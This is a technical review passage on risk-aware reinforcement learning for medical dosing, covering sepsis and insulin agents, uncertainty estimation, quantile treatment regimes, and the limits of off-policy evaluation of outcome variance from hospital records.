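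Suppose two plausible networks each predict two quantiles of the return. For dose X, both predict 0 and 10. For dose Y, one predicts 0 and 0, and the other predicts 10 and 10. Pooling the predictions gives the same four numbers for both doses, with a variance of 25. But X's variance is all aleatoric, because both networks predict the same spread of returns, while Y's is all epistemic, because it comes entirely from the difference between the networks.

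Festor and colleagues tested the method on two small grids. The first had no randomness, but they hid most of the agent's experience of the central square. Epistemic uncertainty was high there. In the second, the agent walked along a cliff, and wind had a 20% chance of pushing it toward the edge at each step. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest far from the goal, where the wind had the most steps left in which to push the agent.

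Festor and colleagues then applied the method to a version of the AI Clinician's task with 752 patient states and 25 actions. States that the agent had visited often mostly had low epistemic uncertainty, as they should. The work ends with a sketch of a screen that shows a recommended dose, a confidence score and how variable the outcome might be. They do not report that any recommendation changed as a result. They aimed to inform doctors about this variability, not to reduce it. They did not test the sepsis agent on patients from another hospital.

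They also suggest that doctors could concentrate on the patients about whom the agent is least certain and leave the others to the agent. That would be risky because low epistemic uncertainty means that the plausible networks make similar predictions, which may all be wrong. If doctors gave vasopressors mainly to patients who looked worse in ways that the records omit, every network would learn the same misleading link between vasopressors and death. More records of the same kind would lower the agent's uncertainty without correcting the error.

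### Letting uncertainty change the dose

Nanayakkara and colleagues designed their agent to account for uncertainty when choosing a treatment. They used data from 18,472 septic patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,828 died in intensive care, and had the agent make a decision every hour. To have enough examples of each action, they limited the choices to three levels of fluid and three of vasopressor. The reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death, with small hourly adjustments for the SOFA score, which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4.

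The method has five steps:

1. A neural network estimates quantities that the monitors do not show, such as the resistance of the blood vessels and the volume of blood per heartbeat. A simple model of the circulation ties these estimates to the measured blood pressure. They matter because low pressure can come from too little blood, which calls for fluid, or from slack vessels, which call for a vasopressor.
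2. A second network learns the distribution of returns for each of the nine actions.
3. The researchers train 25 more such networks on smaller random samples of the patients. The disagreement between their distributions gives the epistemic uncertainty, $u$.
4. Another network learns to predict what doctors would do, which gives each action a probability, $G$.
5. The agent scores each action $a$ in state $s$ and recommends the one with the highest score:

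$$\beta\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(s,a)\big) + (1-\beta)\,G(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

$Q$ is the expected return, and the softmax turns the nine actions' expected returns into positive numbers that add up to 1. The user sets β (the trust in the agent relative to doctors' habits) and λ (the penalty on uncertainty). One setting in the study was β = 0.8 and λ = 0.25. Suppose action A has a softmax value of 0.5, a 10% chance that doctors would choose it and an uncertainty of 0.3. The figures for action B are 0.4, 50% and 0.1. Without the uncertainty penalty, both actions score 0.42. With it, A falls to 0.345 and B to 0.395, so the agent recommends B.

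The penalty probably changed few recommendations for patients who were recovering. Among validation patients who survived, average uncertainty ranged only from 0.083 to 0.089 across the nine actions, so at λ = 0.25 the penalty shifts one action's average score relative to another's by less than 0.002. Among those who died, average uncertainty ranged from 0.268 to 0.362 and was highest for giving no treatment, so the shift could reach about 0.024. Individual states may differ more than these averages.

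Disagreement between the networks affected recommendations for fluids more than those for vasopressors. The agent trained on all patients regularly recommended fluids for survivors who were not critically ill, but the ensemble did not. For patients near death, almost every variant recommended vasopressors, including one that did so only if a set share of the networks agreed. Doctors had given vasopressors in only about 40% of these states, and less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues warn against treating this difference as a mistake by the doctors. Some families had decided to stop extraordinary measures, and the training data did not include those decisions, so agreement between the networks could not reveal them.

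The score uses only the mean of the return distribution, so two actions that differ only in spread get the same $Q$ value. The agent avoids uncertainty in its own estimates, and the researchers leave risk-averse learning to future work. They tested the agent only on other patients from the same database. They chose not to estimate the policy's value from the records because they consider the available methods unreliable for sepsis, and they do not claim that the policy would do better than doctors.

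The researchers also used their judgement to decide how long to train. They stopped after two passes through the data because further training made the results less clinically plausible. In one example, a network trained for seven passes predicted far too good an outcome for a patient who was a few hours from death.

### When can death no longer be avoided?

Return distributions may be more useful as a warning than as a guide to dosing. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that, for validation patients who died, the average distribution already had two peaks 48 hours before death, one near the return for death and one near the return for survival. The peak near the return for death grew as death approached, and it was larger for no treatment than for the other actions. For survivors, nearly all the probability stayed near the return for survival, and the distribution differed little between actions.

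Nanayakkara later replaced the return with the probability of surviving the stay in intensive care:

$$Q_S(s,a) = \big(1-h(s,a)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_S(s',a')\Big]$$

The hazard, $h$, is the probability of dying within the next hour, and $Q_S$ is 1 at discharge and 0 at death. If the hazard is 1% and the best later treatment gives an average survival probability of 80%, then $Q_S$ is 0.99 × 80%, or 79.2%. A state is a dead end if even the best action has a value near zero, which means the model predicts almost certain death under any treatment.

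In the same cohort, this value separated survivors from non-survivors much more clearly than the value from an ordinary agent with rewards of +1 and −1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary agent gave non-survivors a median value above 0.75 in their last 24 hours. The improvement is not surprising, since the separate network that supplied the hazard had already learned to predict these deaths. The clearer separation makes the warnings more believable but is not evidence that the recommended doses are better.

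Fatemi and colleagues studied this problem directly in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021). According to Li, Zhou and Zhu in *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions* (2023), the method assesses regions of risk and identifies treatments to avoid, but gives no meaningful guarantee of near-optimal treatment. That criticism is fair, but a tool that only rules out dangerous treatments could still be useful to a doctor who chooses among the rest.

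A distributional agent could use CVaR to detect dead ends. If death scores −1, survival scores 0, and the best action leaves a probability of death $p$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p}{\alpha}\right\}$$

At α = 50%, CVaR reaches −1 once the probability of death, $p$, reaches 50%, whereas the mean reaches −1 only when death is certain. The warning therefore comes earlier, but up to half of the patients in such a state could still survive. An alarm set at $p$ = 50% would flag the same states, so CVaR adds information only if the outcome has more than two values or the distribution also covers uncertainty about $p$.

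Records also cannot prove that a death was unavoidable. They contain only the treatments that doctors tried, and doctors sometimes stopped treatment at the family's request. An agent could learn from such cases that a survivable state always ends in death. If doctors then withdrew treatment because of the agent's warnings, the new records would seem to confirm those warnings.

### A quantile with a cap on side effects

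Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, come closer to managing the spread of outcomes. A dynamic treatment regime is a series of rules, one for each decision, that choose a treatment from the patient's history. Their method looks for the regime that maximizes a chosen quantile, τ, of the outcome. At τ = 10%, it tries to maximize the outcome level that nine in ten patients exceed.

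There are three versions. The first considers only benefit. The second subtracts a penalty for side effects from the benefit. The third leaves the benefit alone but caps the average burden of each side effect, by default at 15% below the average in the records. To fit the capped version, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Given a target level $q$, it adjusts the rules so that a share 1 − τ of patients should exceed $q$. It also penalizes the square of any excess over a cap.
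2. Given the rules, it raises $q$ as far as it can, with a squared penalty if too few patients would exceed it.

When the estimates still violate a cap, the algorithm increases that penalty, but only up to a limit, so the policy may still exceed the cap. In simulations with two treatments and τ = 10%, the capped version reduced the average burden by 16% compared with the version that ignored side effects. But at best, it met the caps on the two side effects in only 21% and 17% of the runs. The caps also apply to the average across patients, not to each patient.

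The first application used 3,683 courses of antidepressant treatment from All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. The regime chooses one of four classes of antidepressant at each of two decisions. The benefit is the total fall in score on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27. The burden is the number of new diagnoses in twelve groups of side effects. Lei and Qu split the patients at random 100 times, each time learning regimes from 70% of them and testing on the rest. The table shows averages over the splits, with standard deviations in brackets.

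| Regime | PHQ-9 fall, 10% quantile | Burden | PHQ-9 fall, 25% quantile | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit only | −3.59 (3.72) | 0.164 | −0.50 (3.37) | 0.170 |
| Side effects subtracted | −4.12 (3.30) | 0.151 | −1.50 (3.29) | 0.150 |
| Side effects capped | −6.53 (2.32) | 0.293 | −2.32 (2.03) | 0.341 |
| Best earlier quantile method | −4.27 (2.61) | 0.467 | −1.69 (1.53) | 0.496 |

Negative numbers mean that depression got worse. Under the best regime, about one patient in ten would deteriorate by 3.6 points or more. Lei and Qu report that this regime improves on the earlier method by 16% at the 10% quantile and 70% at the 25% quantile. These gains are 0.68 and 1.19 PHQ-9 points, which are small compared with the standard deviations.

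The capped regime's burden was about twice that of the regime that ignored side effects, and its 10% quantile was the worst of all six methods. This may be because twelve caps are hard to meet with so little data. The test relies on patients whose actual treatments match the regime. If doctors had used all 16 sequences of two treatments equally often, only about 70 of the 1,105 test patients would match, and the 10% quantile would depend on about seven of them.

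The version that subtracts side effects looks better, but it gives them an oddly low weight. At the study's setting, the greatest possible side-effect burden at one decision counts as much as a single PHQ-9 point. If the twelve groups count equally, a new diagnosis in one of them counts as about 0.03 points. One of the groups is heart failure or heart attack, which a doctor would surely weigh more heavily.

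It is also unclear whether prioritizing the worst-off patients made a difference, because the comparison on patient data includes neither a regime that maximizes the average outcome nor the treatment doctors actually gave. Lei and Qu did compare their method with average-maximizing ones in a simulation, where it produced better outcomes in the lower tail but a lower average. However, they designed that simulation so that the two goals would conflict. All the tests on patient data used random splits of the same data, not a separate population.

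### Should a sepsis policy favour the best outcomes?

For sepsis, Lei and Qu chose the 75% and 90% quantiles, arguing that upper quantiles may be relevant when the goal is to find treatments associated with strong short-term recovery. They used data on 16,265 patients from MIMIC-III and considered two decisions in the first hours of intensive care, each with four levels of treatment intensity. They measured benefit by the fall in the SOFA score, and burden by combining blood pressure below 65 mmHg with high lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen.

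| Regime | SOFA fall, 75% quantile | Burden | SOFA fall, 90% quantile | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit only | 3.22 (1.23) | 0.192 | 4.95 (1.19) | 0.215 |
| Burden subtracted | 3.06 (1.12) | 0.202 | 4.89 (1.11) | 0.208 |
| Burden capped | 3.59 (1.43) | 0.215 | 5.06 (1.61) | 0.199 |
| Best earlier quantile method | 3.08 (1.66) | 0.212 | 4.69 (0.94) | 0.210 |

This time the capped regime had the best quantiles, but it led the best earlier method by only about 0.5 points at the 75% quantile and 0.4 at the 90% quantile, less than half a standard deviation in each case. It also had the highest burden of all six methods at the 75% quantile.

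The choice of quantile is a bigger problem than the size of the gains. Suppose treatment R improves the SOFA score by 6 points in 15% of patients and worsens it by 4 points in the rest, while treatment S improves it by 3 points in everyone. R worsens the score by 2.5 points on average, but its 90% quantile is an improvement of 6 points, against 3 for S, so a regime that maximizes this quantile would choose R. Maximizing it is therefore risk-seeking, the opposite of using CVaR, and gives no weight to the patients whose organs are failing, who have the most to lose.

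The cap on burden offers some protection, since worsening organ failure often comes with low blood pressure or high lactate. But it limits only an average, and the main results do not include changes in the lower quantiles. An upper quantile is hard to defend as the objective for treating everyone with sepsis, though it could help researchers find treatments that work very well for some patients, whom they could then try to identify in advance.

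### Ranges of near-optimal doses

Insulin doses vary continuously, and many agents draw such doses from a bell curve. Li, Zhou and Zhu point out that a bell curve gives every dose some probability, even a dangerously high one. Their quasi-optimal method gives zero probability to any dose whose expected return is too far below the best.

In the version they used in practice, the expected return is a parabola in the dose, $a$, with its peak at $a^*$ and a curvature set by $c$. The agent then considers only doses in the range

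$$a^* \pm \left(\frac{3\mu}{2c}\right)^{1/3}$$

The parameter μ sets the width of the range. With a best dose of 5 units and $c$ = 0.5, the range is 4 to 6 units at μ = 1/3 and 3 to 7 at μ = 8/3. The range sensibly shrinks when the expected return falls steeply around the best dose. But the researchers chose μ by cross-validation to maximize the return, not by medical judgement about safe doses.

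Li and colleagues connect their work to risk measures such as value at risk, a quantile of the return. The connection is loose, because the equation their algorithm solves contains the expected return but no quantile. So a dose with a good average return and a 1% chance of disaster can stay within the range. However, in their four artificial test problems, the method produced fewer very low returns than a standard bell-curve agent, and about as few as two established safe methods.

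The quasi-optimal method was also tested on records of 12 people with type 1 diabetes, with eight weeks of data for each person. It had the highest estimated improvement in return for nine of the 12. A safety test looked at moments after which glucose had left the range of 4.4–7.8 mmol/L and used a model to predict what would have happened under each policy. Glucose ended in range in 82.2% of the predictions for the quasi-optimal method, 67.3% for a distributional method and 44.6% for the bell-curve agent. But the model was built from the same records, and the percentages do not separate low glucose from high.

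At a glucose level of about 12 mmol/L, the policy suggested only doses between 3.15 and 6.19. This range is less cautious than it looks, because the agent's state contains only glucose, carbohydrate and either movement or heart rate. The policy would suggest the same range to a patient who had injected insulin an hour earlier.

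## Can the spread of outcomes be estimated before a dosing policy is used?

Before a hospital lets a new policy dose patients, it needs to know how widely patients' outcomes will vary and how bad the worst will be. Usually the only evidence is the records of patients whom doctors treated by their own judgement. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how the new policy would perform, but most methods estimate only the mean return. Variance and CVaR are harder to estimate because they depend heavily on bad outcomes, and the records may contain very few of those.

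### Reweighting old patients

Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20 of 100 patients, chosen at random, and the new policy always gives the high dose. Importance weighting uses these 20 patients to represent all 100. Each had a 20% chance of getting the high dose, so each has a weight of five, and the other 80 have a weight of zero. If 18 of the 20 had a return of −4 and two had −28, the estimated mean is −6.4 and the estimated variance is 51.84.

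Both estimates depend on the two patients who had bad outcomes. If one of them had done well, the estimated variance would be 27.36, and the average over the worst tenth would rise from −28 to −16. If the true rate of bad outcomes is one in ten, a sample of 20 patients has a 12% chance of including no bad outcomes, and the estimated variance would then be zero.

Repeated decisions make this much worse. With three such choices in a row, the chance that a patient received the high dose every time, and so matches the policy throughout, is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Each patient who does match counts 125 times. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that when a policy always recommends one particular dose, the method in effect discards every history that departs from it even once.

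Researchers often report an effective sample size, which indicates how many patients really contribute to the estimate. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give the formula, where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example with one decision, the effective sample size is 100²/500, or 20. It can be much smaller in real records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 for its main policy, from 500 test patients. One patient had about two thirds of the total weight, even after a cap on the ratios had changed 47% of them. For another policy, one patient had nearly all the weight. A weighted estimate of return variance would then be close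 to zero, because a single patient's return has no spread.

Many studies divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Suppose that by chance 25 of the 100 patients received the high dose, with an average return of −6.4. The weights add up to 125, so the plain method gives a mean of −8 and the adjusted method gives −6.4. The adjustment makes estimates less noisy but introduces some bias in small samples. The developers of the AI Clinician used it, and they acknowledged in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that their confidence interval might be biased too.

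### Estimating the variance correctly

Multiplying each patient's return by the patient's weight and taking the ordinary variance of the results gives the wrong variance, because the calculation also includes the spread of the weights. In the example, it produces 18 values of −20, two of −140 and 80 zeros. These have the correct mean of −6.4, but their variance is about 423 instead of 51.84. More records would not fix the error. If all 20 high-dose patients had a return of exactly −6.4, the method would give a variance of about 164 when the correct value is zero.

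*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) proves that this shortcut can stay wrong no matter how much data there is. The paper also considers weighting each patient's squared distance from the estimated mean. This estimate approaches the true variance as data grows, but it is biased in small samples because each patient's weight is applied to the squared distance and also used to estimate the mean.

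Their own estimator subtracts the square of the mean return from the mean squared return. It splits the records into two halves, estimates the mean return separately in each, and multiplies the two results:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i^2 \;-\; \hat\mu_1\,\hat\mu_2$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the weighted mean returns in the two halves. Their product never multiplies a patient's weight by itself, which removes the bias. In the example, the first term is 92.8. If each half contains ten high-dose patients, one of whom did badly, both means are −6.4 and the estimate is 92.8 − 40.96 = 51.84. If both bad outcomes fall in the same half, the means are −8.8 and −4, and the estimate is 57.6.

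The estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a real variance. Replacing negative estimates with zero is practical, but it brings back some bias.

Chandak and colleagues also reduce the noise from long courses of treatment. The squared return is a sum of products of two rewards, and each product can be weighted using only the decisions up to the later reward. In the example with three decisions, the full weight is 125, but the weight is only 25 for the product of the first two rewards and 5 for the square of the first reward.

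### Putting limits on the variance

A single estimate of the variance doesn't show how far it might be from the true value, so Chandak and colleagues also calculate a range that contains the true variance with a chosen probability. They first find ranges for the mean of the squared return and for the mean return. If these are 80 to 110 and −8 to −5, the square of the mean return lies between 25 and 64, so the variance lies between 80 − 64 = 16 and 110 − 25 = 85.

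Standard formulas for such ranges depend on the largest possible value, which is a problem when weights can be enormous. If doctors choose each recorded dose with a probability of just over 10%, a course with ten decisions can have a weight of almost 10 billion. For a lower limit, the researchers can cut off very large values, because doing so can only lower the average. For an upper limit, they first subtract the highest possible return from every return, so that no value is above zero. Cutting off the extreme negative values can then only raise the average. They add the subtracted amount back at the end, which works because the weights average 1.

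The resulting limits hold with the stated probability but are often wide. Bootstrapping gives narrower limits by drawing many new samples from the existing records, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the variance estimate changes between them. The bootstrap limits are approximate and can fail more often than stated, especially when there are few records.

Chandak and colleagues tested all this in the type 1 diabetes simulator that other dosing researchers use. Each simulated course lasted a day, and a standard formula set the insulin dose:

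$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{current glucose} - \text{target glucose}}{CF} + \frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}$$

The policy chose the two personal settings, $CF$ and $CR$. The records came from a policy halfway between the one under test and a random one. Over 100 trials, the new estimator closely followed the true variance. The shortcut's estimates were so far off that they did not fit on the graph, and the second simple method was visibly biased when there were few records. The guaranteed limits held but were wider than the bootstrap limits.

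This is good evidence that the statistics work, but the test was much easier than real dosing. The policy effectively made one decision per course, so the weights were never multiplied across decisions. The researchers also knew the exact probability of every recorded choice, which nobody knows for a doctor's decisions. They write that their method is not applicable where someone needs firm guarantees from records without these probabilities, so it cannot provide such guarantees from ordinary hospital records.

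### From variance to the whole distribution

An estimate of the whole return distribution gives the variance, the quantiles and CVaR. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that the return is at most $x$ by adding the weights of all patients whose return was at most $x$ and dividing by the total number of patients. In the original example, this gives a probability of 10% for $x = -28$ and 100% for $x = -4$.

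Their method, UnO, then puts limits around the whole curve and searches for the worst distribution that fits between them. Suppose −4 and −28 are the only possible returns, and the limits put the share of patients with −28 between 4% and 20%. The variance is then between about 22 and 92, and CVaR at 25% is between −23.2 and −7.8. All these limits hold simultaneously with the stated probability, so a hospital can check several measures without weakening the guarantee.

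In tests that included the diabetes simulator, UnO often needed only about a tenth as much data as the earlier method to bound the variance. Bounding the variance or CVaR still took more data than bounding the median, because both depend on the tails. UnO can also allow for a change of population. If the new patients' curve differs from the old one by at most 5 percentage points anywhere, the researcher widens the limits by 5 points. That maximum difference has to be assumed because it cannot be estimated from the records.

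UnO still multiplies weights over a course of treatment, so its noise can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this by training a model to predict the new policy's return from each state and dose, one step at a time. A patient who followed the policy for only one step can still contribute, so Lee et al. distinguish the low effective sample size of their weights from the amount of data behind their fitted estimate. However, fitted Q-evaluation relies more heavily on the model and on the state containing everything relevant.

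Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation*, extend this approach to whole distributions. They tested it on standard control problems and Atari games, not on patients. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, show that their method can estimate the full distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need for the mean. This does not make every part of the distribution equally accurate, and the lower tail matters most for a dosing policy. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out the tails in its error analysis and argues for a degree of pessimism that differs between quantiles.

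### When sicker patients get higher doses

The calculations so far assume that doctors chose the dose at random, or at least that the records contain every reason for their choice that also affects the outcome. Any such reason missing from the records confounds the estimate.

Suppose half of the 100 patients are frail. Frail patients have a 20% chance of a return of −28 whatever the dose, and the others always have −4, so the true variance is still 51.84. Doctors give the high dose to 18 frail patients and two others. If the records do not mention frailty, each of these 20 patients counts five times, and the expected share of bad outcomes is 18% instead of 10%. The estimated mean is then about −8.3 and the estimated variance about 85, so the high dose appears to make returns worse and more variable, although it has no effect on them.

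If the records include frailty, the researcher can correct the weights. A frail patient had a 36% chance of the high dose and counts about 2.8 times, while a non-frail patient had a 4% chance and counts 25 times. The estimated share of bad outcomes returns to 10% on average. But correcting the bias increases the estimator's variance, because two non-frail patients now represent fifty and the effective sample size falls from 20 to about 7.

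UnO can handle unrecorded factors if the data include the probability of each dose at the time it was chosen. Researchers can record that probability when a computer or a randomized trial assigns the doses. When doctors choose the doses, researchers have to estimate it from records that lack those factors.

Confounding can also enter through the reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 stroke patients from a South Korean registry. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later. Importance weighting was unusable because its effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation. The learned policy appeared to improve on doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048), or by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward also penalized early deterioration. A standard check suggested that only a very strong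 unrecorded factor could explain the second result.

But disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and sicker patients also received different treatment. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, then rewarded the agent only for doing better than that prediction. The improvement shrank from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The adjustment can also remove some of a real treatment effect, but Rhee estimates that it removes at most about 27%, far too little to explain the drop. The work is a preprint by a single author at a medical AI company and uses one country's registry, so other groups should repeat it.

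In Rhee's study of average improvement, the prediction model explained 70% of the variation in disability without using any information about treatment. Most of the spread in these outcomes therefore reflects differences between patients before treatment. A policy could appear to reduce return variance only because the patients whose treatment matched it were more alike.

### Doses that doctors never gave

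*Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) lists three conditions for estimating a return distribution from records: the state must contain everything relevant to what happens next, no unrecorded factor may influence both dose and outcome, and the records must include every choice the new policy might make. If doctors never gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the third condition fails, and weighting the records cannot make up for the missing data. A fitted model will still produce a number for that dose, but only by extrapolating from other doses.

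Gaps in the data can make a terrible policy look good. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who declined to use off-policy evaluation for their sepsis agent, describe a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so the records of those who died after treatment don't match the policy and get weights near zero. These records contain most of the negative rewards. With those rewards barely counted, the policy gets an excellent score, and its return variance would look low as well.

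Researchers can at least look for cases where a policy recommends something doctors did not do. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) describes doctors' habits through a small number of typical past patients and compares those habits with two sepsis policies, the AI Clinician and one that never gives drugs. The comparison makes such cases easier to find and makes it easier to see which patients account for a policy's estimated value.

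Another option is to ask experts what would probably have happened under a treatment that a patient did not receive. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) tested this in a sepsis simulator. With ideal answers, the effective sample size was 994 for 1,000 simulated courses. Real experts would have to guess, and they would probably find the spread of outcomes harder to guess than the most likely outcome.

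### How long is one time step?

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning methods are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore divide each patient's record into intervals, usually four hours long in sepsis studies. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, whose records lasted up to 80 hours. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. Each step adds another ratio to the weight, so shorter steps increase the estimator's variance.

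To keep the estimates usable, Sun and Tang capped the total weight at $1.438^H$ for $H$ steps. The cap is about 1,400 for 20 steps but more than 4 trillion for 80. They also made each policy follow the doctors' estimated habits 10% of the time. This prevents weights of zero, but the policy they evaluated was slightly different from the one the agent had learned. Longer steps make evaluation less noisy but can make the policy worse. With one of their two learning methods, steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall.

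Time bins can also make the evaluation wrong. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, February 2026) examined 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin. Staff typically raised the insulin rate about 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. Suppose a high reading comes at 10:10 and the increase at 10:24. With two-hour bins, the recommended method pairs the insulin rate from 10:00 to 12:00 with the average glucose from 8:00 to 10:00. The increase then appears to come before the high reading, and an agent could learn that insulin raises glucose. Binning reversed the order of more than 70% of these pairs of high readings and insulin increases.

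Averaging also hides dangerous readings. Glucose levels of 3 and 9 mmol/L in the same bin average to 6, the ideal value in Keramati and colleagues' reward. If a researcher calculates the reward from that average, the per-step reward variance doesn't reflect the swing either.

### A simulated trial of binning

Frost and colleagues then measured the effect on safety with 30 virtual patients from the diabetes simulator, using 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A moderately good agent stood in for a doctor and adjusted the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three kinds of offline agent on four versions of its records: the original timings, ten-minute steps, two-hour bins and four-hour bins. They trained each combination 50 times and let the resulting agents treat the test patients for up to 48 hours.

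Agents trained on binned timings did up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timings. Every agent trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated doctor. Only agents trained on the original timings consistently improved both time in range and the share of courses that ended early because of extremely low or high glucose.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem. On binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved, because the records it used contained the same distortions that had skewed the agents' learning. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timings and on data in ten-minute steps. Of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data along the time axis.

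The effect may differ in size in hospitals, because the simulated decision times were unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. The trial also compared only average returns, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the training runs. It therefore does not measure how much binning distorts estimates of variance or CVaR. The distortion could well be larger for those estimates, because averaging removes the extremes that both depend on.

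Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real decision times and discounting later rewards by elapsed time. This should also help with importance weighting, because a course of treatment then has one ratio per real decision. A patient whose insulin rate stays the same for two hours adds one ratio instead of twelve.

### How many records are enough?

In the original example, two of the 20 matching patients had bad outcomes. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of bad outcomes runs from about 1% to 32%. If −4 and −28 are the only possible returns, the variance could be from about 7 to 125 and the CVaR at 25% from about −5 to −28, ranges too wide for a hospital to base a decision on.

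Estimating a 10% share of bad outcomes to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 matching patients. At that precision, the variance lies between about 42 and 61, and CVaR at 25% between −15.5 and −11.7. Ruling out a 1% risk of disaster with 95% confidence takes about 300 matching patients with no disasters among them. The table shows how many records are needed to find enough matching patients if doctors randomly choose the policy's dose 20% of the time at every decision.

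| Decisions per course | Weight of a matching patient | Records to rule out a 1% disaster | Records to know a 10% share within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,500 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 125 | 37,500 | 107,500 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 2.9 billion | 8.4 billion |

Far fewer records are needed if the new policy stays close to current practice. If doctors choose its dose 90% of the time, about 35% of patients match it through ten decisions, and about 2,500 records are enough for the last column. Old records can support a claim about variance or the worst outcomes when a policy makes few decisions or changes little, if they also contain the doctors' reasons. For a sepsis policy that makes 20 decisions and often departs from what doctors do, importance weighting cannot support such a claim with any realistic number of records. A fitted model needs far fewer records, but the accuracy of its estimate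 of the worst outcomes depends on its assumptions about patients whom nobody has treated that way.

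## Why have so few safe reinforcement learning studies dealt with medicine?

Few dosing agents try to limit how widely patients' outcomes vary. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found the same shortage when they catalogued the kinds of risk in safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep agents from doing harm. They searched six digital libraries for papers in English from January 2017 to August 2022 and got 418 results, of which 72 met their criteria. A paper had to make safety, uncertainty or another form of risk part of its problem or solution, propose or extend a method, test it in an experiment, and appear in an AI-related venue.

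The 72 papers contain 168 experiments. Of these, 62 involve robot control and 42 involve moving an agent around a grid, together 62% of the total. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also counted 178 risk factors, their term for dangerous or undesirable features of a task, such as a hole that the agent can fall into. Two of the 178 are in medicine, and both are tied to variance. The team had expected more studies of risk in medicine and economics.

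### One paper with a doubtful label

Both medical risk factors come from one paper. The mapping's table of techniques has only one medical entry, and the text cites Keramati and colleagues' study as its example of a medical risk that can kill. That study also appears in the lists of papers with high-severity and with fatal risks. It used simulated HIV and diabetes patients, so the two risk factors are probably the two diseases.

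The label "variance" fits this study badly. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use it for tasks in which an action always leads to the same next state but earns a random reward. In the diabetes simulation, a given glucose level always earns the same reward, and the randomness is in the insulin injection. The mapping also has a category called "random transition", for cases where something other than the agent's chosen action happens. A patient receiving 13 units of insulin when the agent ordered 12 fits that description almost exactly. Severe hypoglycaemia could also count as a "hazard state", a condition that the agent should avoid.

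The mapping also mislabels the medical paper's technique. It puts the paper under weighted sums of return and risk, such as the mean return minus a multiple of its variance. But Keramati and colleagues maximize CVaR alone, so their objective has no separate risk term to weight.

The finding that medical risks all concern variance therefore depends on how one team classified a single paper, whose method is not designed to minimize variance. This finding is not evidence that medical researchers in general think of risk as variance.

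### What the search missed

The search terms were "safe reinforcement learning", "safe RL", or "reinforcement learning" together with a phrase such as "risk sensitive" or "risk management". Papers that call their agents risk-averse, risk-aware, robust or conservative would turn up only if they also used one of those phrases. Medical papers often use other words. For example, *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a sepsis agent by Tu and colleagues that deliberately underestimates the value of rarely used treatments. This safety measure is usually called "conservative Q-learning".

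Villalobos-Arias and colleagues did not search PubMed, the main index of medical research. This probably made only a limited difference, because two of the libraries they did search, Scopus and Web of Science, also cover medical journals. The bigger obstacles were that they limited the review to computer science, engineering and closely related fields, and required studies to appear in an AI-related venue. A warfarin study in a cardiology journal would have failed both criteria, even if it carefully modelled the risk of bleeding.

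At least five studies from 2020 to 2022 deal with danger or uncertainty in treatment but are not among the 72. They are Yamagata and colleagues' insulin planner, the sepsis agents of Festor and colleagues and of Nanayakkara and colleagues, Fatemi and colleagues' work on medical dead ends, and Louis and colleagues' insulin agent. The last has "safe reinforcement learning" in its title, but it is a 2022 workshop paper, so the libraries may not have indexed it or it may have appeared after August. Some of the five might have failed another of the mapping's conditions, but its count of one medical paper is clearly too low.

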